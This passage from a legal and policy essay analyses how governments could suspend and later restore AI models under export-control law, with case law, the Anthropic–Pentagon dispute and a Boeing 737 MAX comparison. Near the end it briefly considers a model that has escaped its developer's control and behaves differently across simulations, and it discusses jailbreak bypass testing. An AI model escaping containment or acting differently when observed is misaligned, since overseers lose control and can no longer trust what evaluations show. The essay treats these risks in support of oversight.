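An order against a nuclear plant can take effect immediately if "adequate evidence" supports it, which is a low standard. The FRONTIER Act would use the same phrase for a provisional order against an AI model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also shut down plants because of how people ran them. In March 1987 it closed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant did not restart until 1989. An AI developer that ignored warnings about its test agents would be a similar case, since repairing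 the model would not change how the company operates.

### Why export orders are hard to take to court

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge cancel a decision that is arbitrary or breaks the law. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from that Act. The Commerce Department can therefore impose a control without a hearing, and a company cannot ask a judge to overturn it on the basis of poor evidence alone.

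Larch could appeal to the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, but the order would stay in force unless the under secretary suspended it. In June, Larch would have had to ask the under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, to overrule a letter from his superior, Lutnick.

A company can probably still sue on two grounds. It can claim that the order violates the Constitution, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that a law limiting court review does not block constitutional claims unless Congress clearly intended it to. It can also argue that an official acted entirely outside the powers Congress granted. Lawfare makes both points about one of the laws the Pentagon used against Anthropic, and the reasoning should apply to export control too.

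Arguments that an agency exceeded its powers rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend a Commerce export restriction that a Chinese textile company had challenged on this ground. The company had to show that Commerce had plainly violated a specific, mandatory limit in the statute. In 2025 the Supreme Court described this kind of claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". Anthropic might therefore lose a reasonable dispute over whether using Fable counts as an "export", even if its reading were the better one.

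### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

The known lawsuit against the June order came from a customer, not from Anthropic. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada, who lost access to the models they used. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to block enforcement in the meantime.

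Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its answers were exempt as "informational materials", as Harvard Law Review notes. This may have been its most useful argument, because it relies on a specific prohibition, as the test in *Esquel* requires. But even if the argument defeated one of Lutnick's two grounds, the other, the rule on military intelligence, might still support the order.

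TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that, according to Legion's complaint, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order or face penalties. That detail is doubtful, because Legion may have confused the order with the earlier telephone demand, which did have a 90-minute deadline.

Lutnick withdrew the controls seven days after Legion sued. This restored what Legion wanted, so an injunction would have had little further effect. No ruling on Legion's claims appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

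Such a case can continue after the order ends. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had removed a man from its no-fly list, but the Supreme Court let his lawsuit go forward because officials had not shown that he would stay off it. Lutnick expressly reserved the power to reimpose controls, which would help Legion make the same argument. A court can also hear a dispute that is likely to recur but always ends too quickly for a ruling. But Legion would have to show that it was likely to lose access again, and a repeat is less certain for one customer than for Anthropic.

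### Are models and their answers speech?

Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They also expect courts to protect text that people use a model to produce, without giving the model itself any speech rights.

Their main precedent for software is *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a mathematician who needed a government licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled for him because programmers use source code to communicate ideas. Mark and Scher read the panel as rejecting speech protection for object code, which only computers are meant to read, but the panel left that question open. The full court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never issued a new one. *Bernstein* is therefore weak support for either side in a dispute about weights.

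Larch's customers have a stronger speech claim than the one Larch has over the files. A lawyer who drafts a brief with Heron is producing her own speech, and a shutdown removes her tool, but she can still write the brief with another model or without one. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that threatened to close an app with 170 million American users, on the ground that China could collect their data. If national security could justify that, it could probably justify suspending one of several competing AI models.

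The comparison is limited because Congress passed the TikTok law after long debate and gave the company 270 days to find a buyer, while Lutnick acted alone and gave no notice. If a court treated a ban on Heron as a licensing system for speech, it might require the safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film-censorship case. Officials would have to decide quickly, and a court would have to review the decision promptly. The limits on reviewing export controls make prompt review hard.

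A narrower order may raise a harder speech question. Courts are usually more suspicious of an order that forbids Heron to discuss one subject, such as viruses, than of one that switches it off entirely. The government would do better to restrict a defined function, such as producing working attack code, than to ban discussion of a topic. The speech objection is a good reason to draft an order carefully, but it probably would not defeat one based on strong evidence.

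### Does a shutdown take property?

The government must pay for private property that it takes for public use. A rule that only limits how an owner uses property can also count as a taking if it goes far enough. Courts consider how much value the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected and what kind of action the government took.

Anthropic would have had a weak takings claim over Fable. It kept the weights, continued to sell its other models and got Fable back within three weeks. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that even a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking. Anthropic also knew it was selling a product with military uses in a field the government already regulated.

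Legion would find it even harder to claim payment for its contractual right. In *Omnia v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output during the First World War, so a customer lost a valuable contract. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it.

A deletion order would give Larch a stronger claim because it would permanently destroy a very expensive asset. Even then, the government could cite *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which Virginia cut down diseased cedar trees to protect apple orchards and did not have to pay for the trees. Larch would have its strongest claim if officials seized Heron's weights and used the model themselves. But a successful claim usually leads to payment, possibly years later, and not to the return of the model.

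### Retaliation and the "supply chain risk" label

The government may not punish a company for protected speech, even with a power it could lawfully use for another reason. This objection drew unusual attention in June because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts. Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling the company out.

The earlier dispute was about a contract. Anthropic let the military use Claude but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop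 using its products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with it.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, which let the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products someone might sabotage or manipulate. The public could still use Claude, so the designation was not a stop order. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so two courts ruled on the same facts, and they reached opposite conclusions.

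The government argued that it could not trust Anthropic because the company might cut off the military at any time over its "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

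On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The main evidence was the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael had written in a memo that the company's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials had also called a deal "very close" immediately after the designation, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

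Lin also found that prior notice would have mattered. Michael had assumed that Anthropic could switch off or alter a model during a military operation. The versions running on the Pentagon's systems were static, and Anthropic could not access them. The company could have explained this in a day. The government did not contest the point in court and argued instead that future versions might contain hidden changes.

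The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority did not require a bad motive, because Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves whatever its intentions. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that Hegseth had acted because the company rejected a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deceptive, subversive acts but not a supplier that openly enforced its own restrictions.

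The majority also excused the missing notice. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, 15 days after the first notice, and Hegseth rejected the company's reply on 3 June. The court held that Anthropic could no longer show that the delay had harmed it. This rule would be troubling for stop orders, because a developer that loses its customers for three months is harmed by the wait even if officials would have reached the same decision after a hearing.

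Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

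A retaliation claim over the June order would be weaker than the one Anthropic won in California. Amazon and other companies had warned officials about Fable, the reported text of Lutnick's letter contains no attack on Anthropic's opinions, and the government restored both models within weeks. It also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. In Anthropic's favour, rival models could reproduce the reported bypass and stayed on sale, and the government never published its reasons. A court would ask whether officials would have issued the same order against a company they liked. A written finding comparing Fable with its rivals would have helped answer that question.

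### What Anthropic and five senators wanted

Anthropic's objections in the two disputes amount to a standard for a fair process. In the Pentagon case, it wanted notice, the factual basis for the decision and a chance to correct mistakes before it took effect. In June, it objected to receiving only verbal evidence and to a worldwide shutdown over a narrow flaw that other models shared. To meet that standard, officials would have to describe the flaw in writing, test rival models for it and choose a remedy that matched its severity.

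This standard is reasonable for most cases, but a developer could exploit it by disputing every test while attackers used the model. A government could reduce that risk by imposing a short, narrow restriction during the dispute.

In the August letter warning about Chinese models, published by Senator Schiff's office, five Democratic senators also asked the administration to explain its rules within 30 days. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly asked what notice companies would receive, how they could submit technical evidence, when officials would decide and how a company could appeal. They also asked how the government would distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a repairable weakness from an ability that creates an unacceptable risk.

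They also asked about informal pressure: what legal authority officials rely on when threatening export controls to get a developer to change a model, and how officials record the change. A developer can appeal against an order, but if it makes the change after a phone call, there is no order to appeal against. The letter had no legal force.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a useful comparison because regulators stopped a product that was already in wide use and later let it return under published conditions. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

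| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 March 2019 | China, the EU and then the United States ground the aircraft |
| June 2019 | FAA pilots find another fault during simulator tests |
| 29 June–1 July 2020 | The FAA and Boeing carry out certification flights |
| August 2020 | The FAA publishes the proposed repairs for comment |
| 18 November 2020 | The FAA lifts its order and makes the repairs compulsory |
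| December 2020 | Passenger flights resume in Brazil and the United States |
| January 2021 | EU regulators approve the aircraft's return |
| January 2023 | Passenger flights resume in China |

The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Before any plane could carry passengers again, its airline had to install new software that compared two sensors and limited how often MCAS could act. The airline also had to reroute some wiring, test the sensors and fly the plane once without passengers. Pilots needed new training, including time in a simulator. The FAA inspected newly built planes itself instead of leaving that to Boeing.

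Several parts of this process would suit Heron. The FAA required specific repairs before the plane could return to service, and its own pilots tested them. It published the proposal, so outsiders could find mistakes. Even after the FAA lifted the order, each plane had to meet the conditions before it could fly again. Other countries also made their own decisions, as they might if the US government declared Heron safe.

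But unlike a faulty sensor, an attacker learns from a repair. Boeing could show that MCAS would no longer respond to one bad reading, whereas people would immediately start looking for ways around Larch's new filter. The FAA also had detailed safety standards before the crashes, while no government has a comparable standard for how resistant an AI model must be to misuse.

AI also advances faster than aviation. Open-weight models are months behind the leading closed ones at hacking, so after 20 months attackers could probably download something better than Heron, and the suspension would mostly be hurting Larch and its customers. The FAA also knew which planes existed, while no regulator can be sure it has found every copy of a model.

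### Who must prove safety, and how

At first, the government should have to prove that the model is dangerous, because it is interrupting a lawful business. Once the government has made a full finding, Larch should have to show that its repair works, since Larch knows the model best and might otherwise gain by withholding information. The order should specify in advance the test that the repair must pass. Nobody can prove that a model has no bypass, so requiring Larch to show that Heron is "safe" would amount to a permanent ban.

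Suppose the order requires that a known technique succeed less than 1% of the time. If testers made 299 independent attempts and all failed, they could be 95% confident that Larch had met the target. To be equally confident of a rate below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes. Even a 1% rate may be too high for a technique that criminals can automate, because 10,000 attempts would produce about 100 successes.

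Such a test covers only the technique that officials already know about. Testers should also have a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to look for new ones, and officials should compare the results with those for models still on sale. If Heron resists attack about as well as those models and its abilities are no more dangerous, keeping it offline is hard to justify.

A model that has escaped its developer's control needs a different test. Good behavior in a simulation is weak evidence, since the same model can behave differently in another one. Larch should have to show that its isolated machines would contain Heron even if Heron tried to escape. Larch could then resume internal use on those machines before any customer regained access.

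Heron could return in stages, first to government testers and repair staff, then to vetted defenders, then to businesses with verified accounts and finally to the public. Officials should set a decision date for each stage. Otherwise a temporary list of approved users can become an indefinite licensing system that favors the companies on the list.

A provisional order should expire unless officials produce a full finding by a set date. This puts pressure on them to finish on time, but a dangerous model could return to use if they miss the deadline. The law could therefore allow one short extension if a judge agrees that the danger continues.

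Both the order and the decision to lift it need to cover changed models. Changes can otherwise escape review, as when Boeing made MCAS much more powerful late in development and some of the regulators evaluating the plane did not know. Approval for Heron should apply only to the tested weights and safeguards used together. If Larch later wanted to loosen the filter because it blocked too many harmless requests, it should have to repeat the relevant test first. A fix to the app's appearance should need no approval. If a new model is trained from Heron, officials should test whether the original danger remains, even if the model has a new name.
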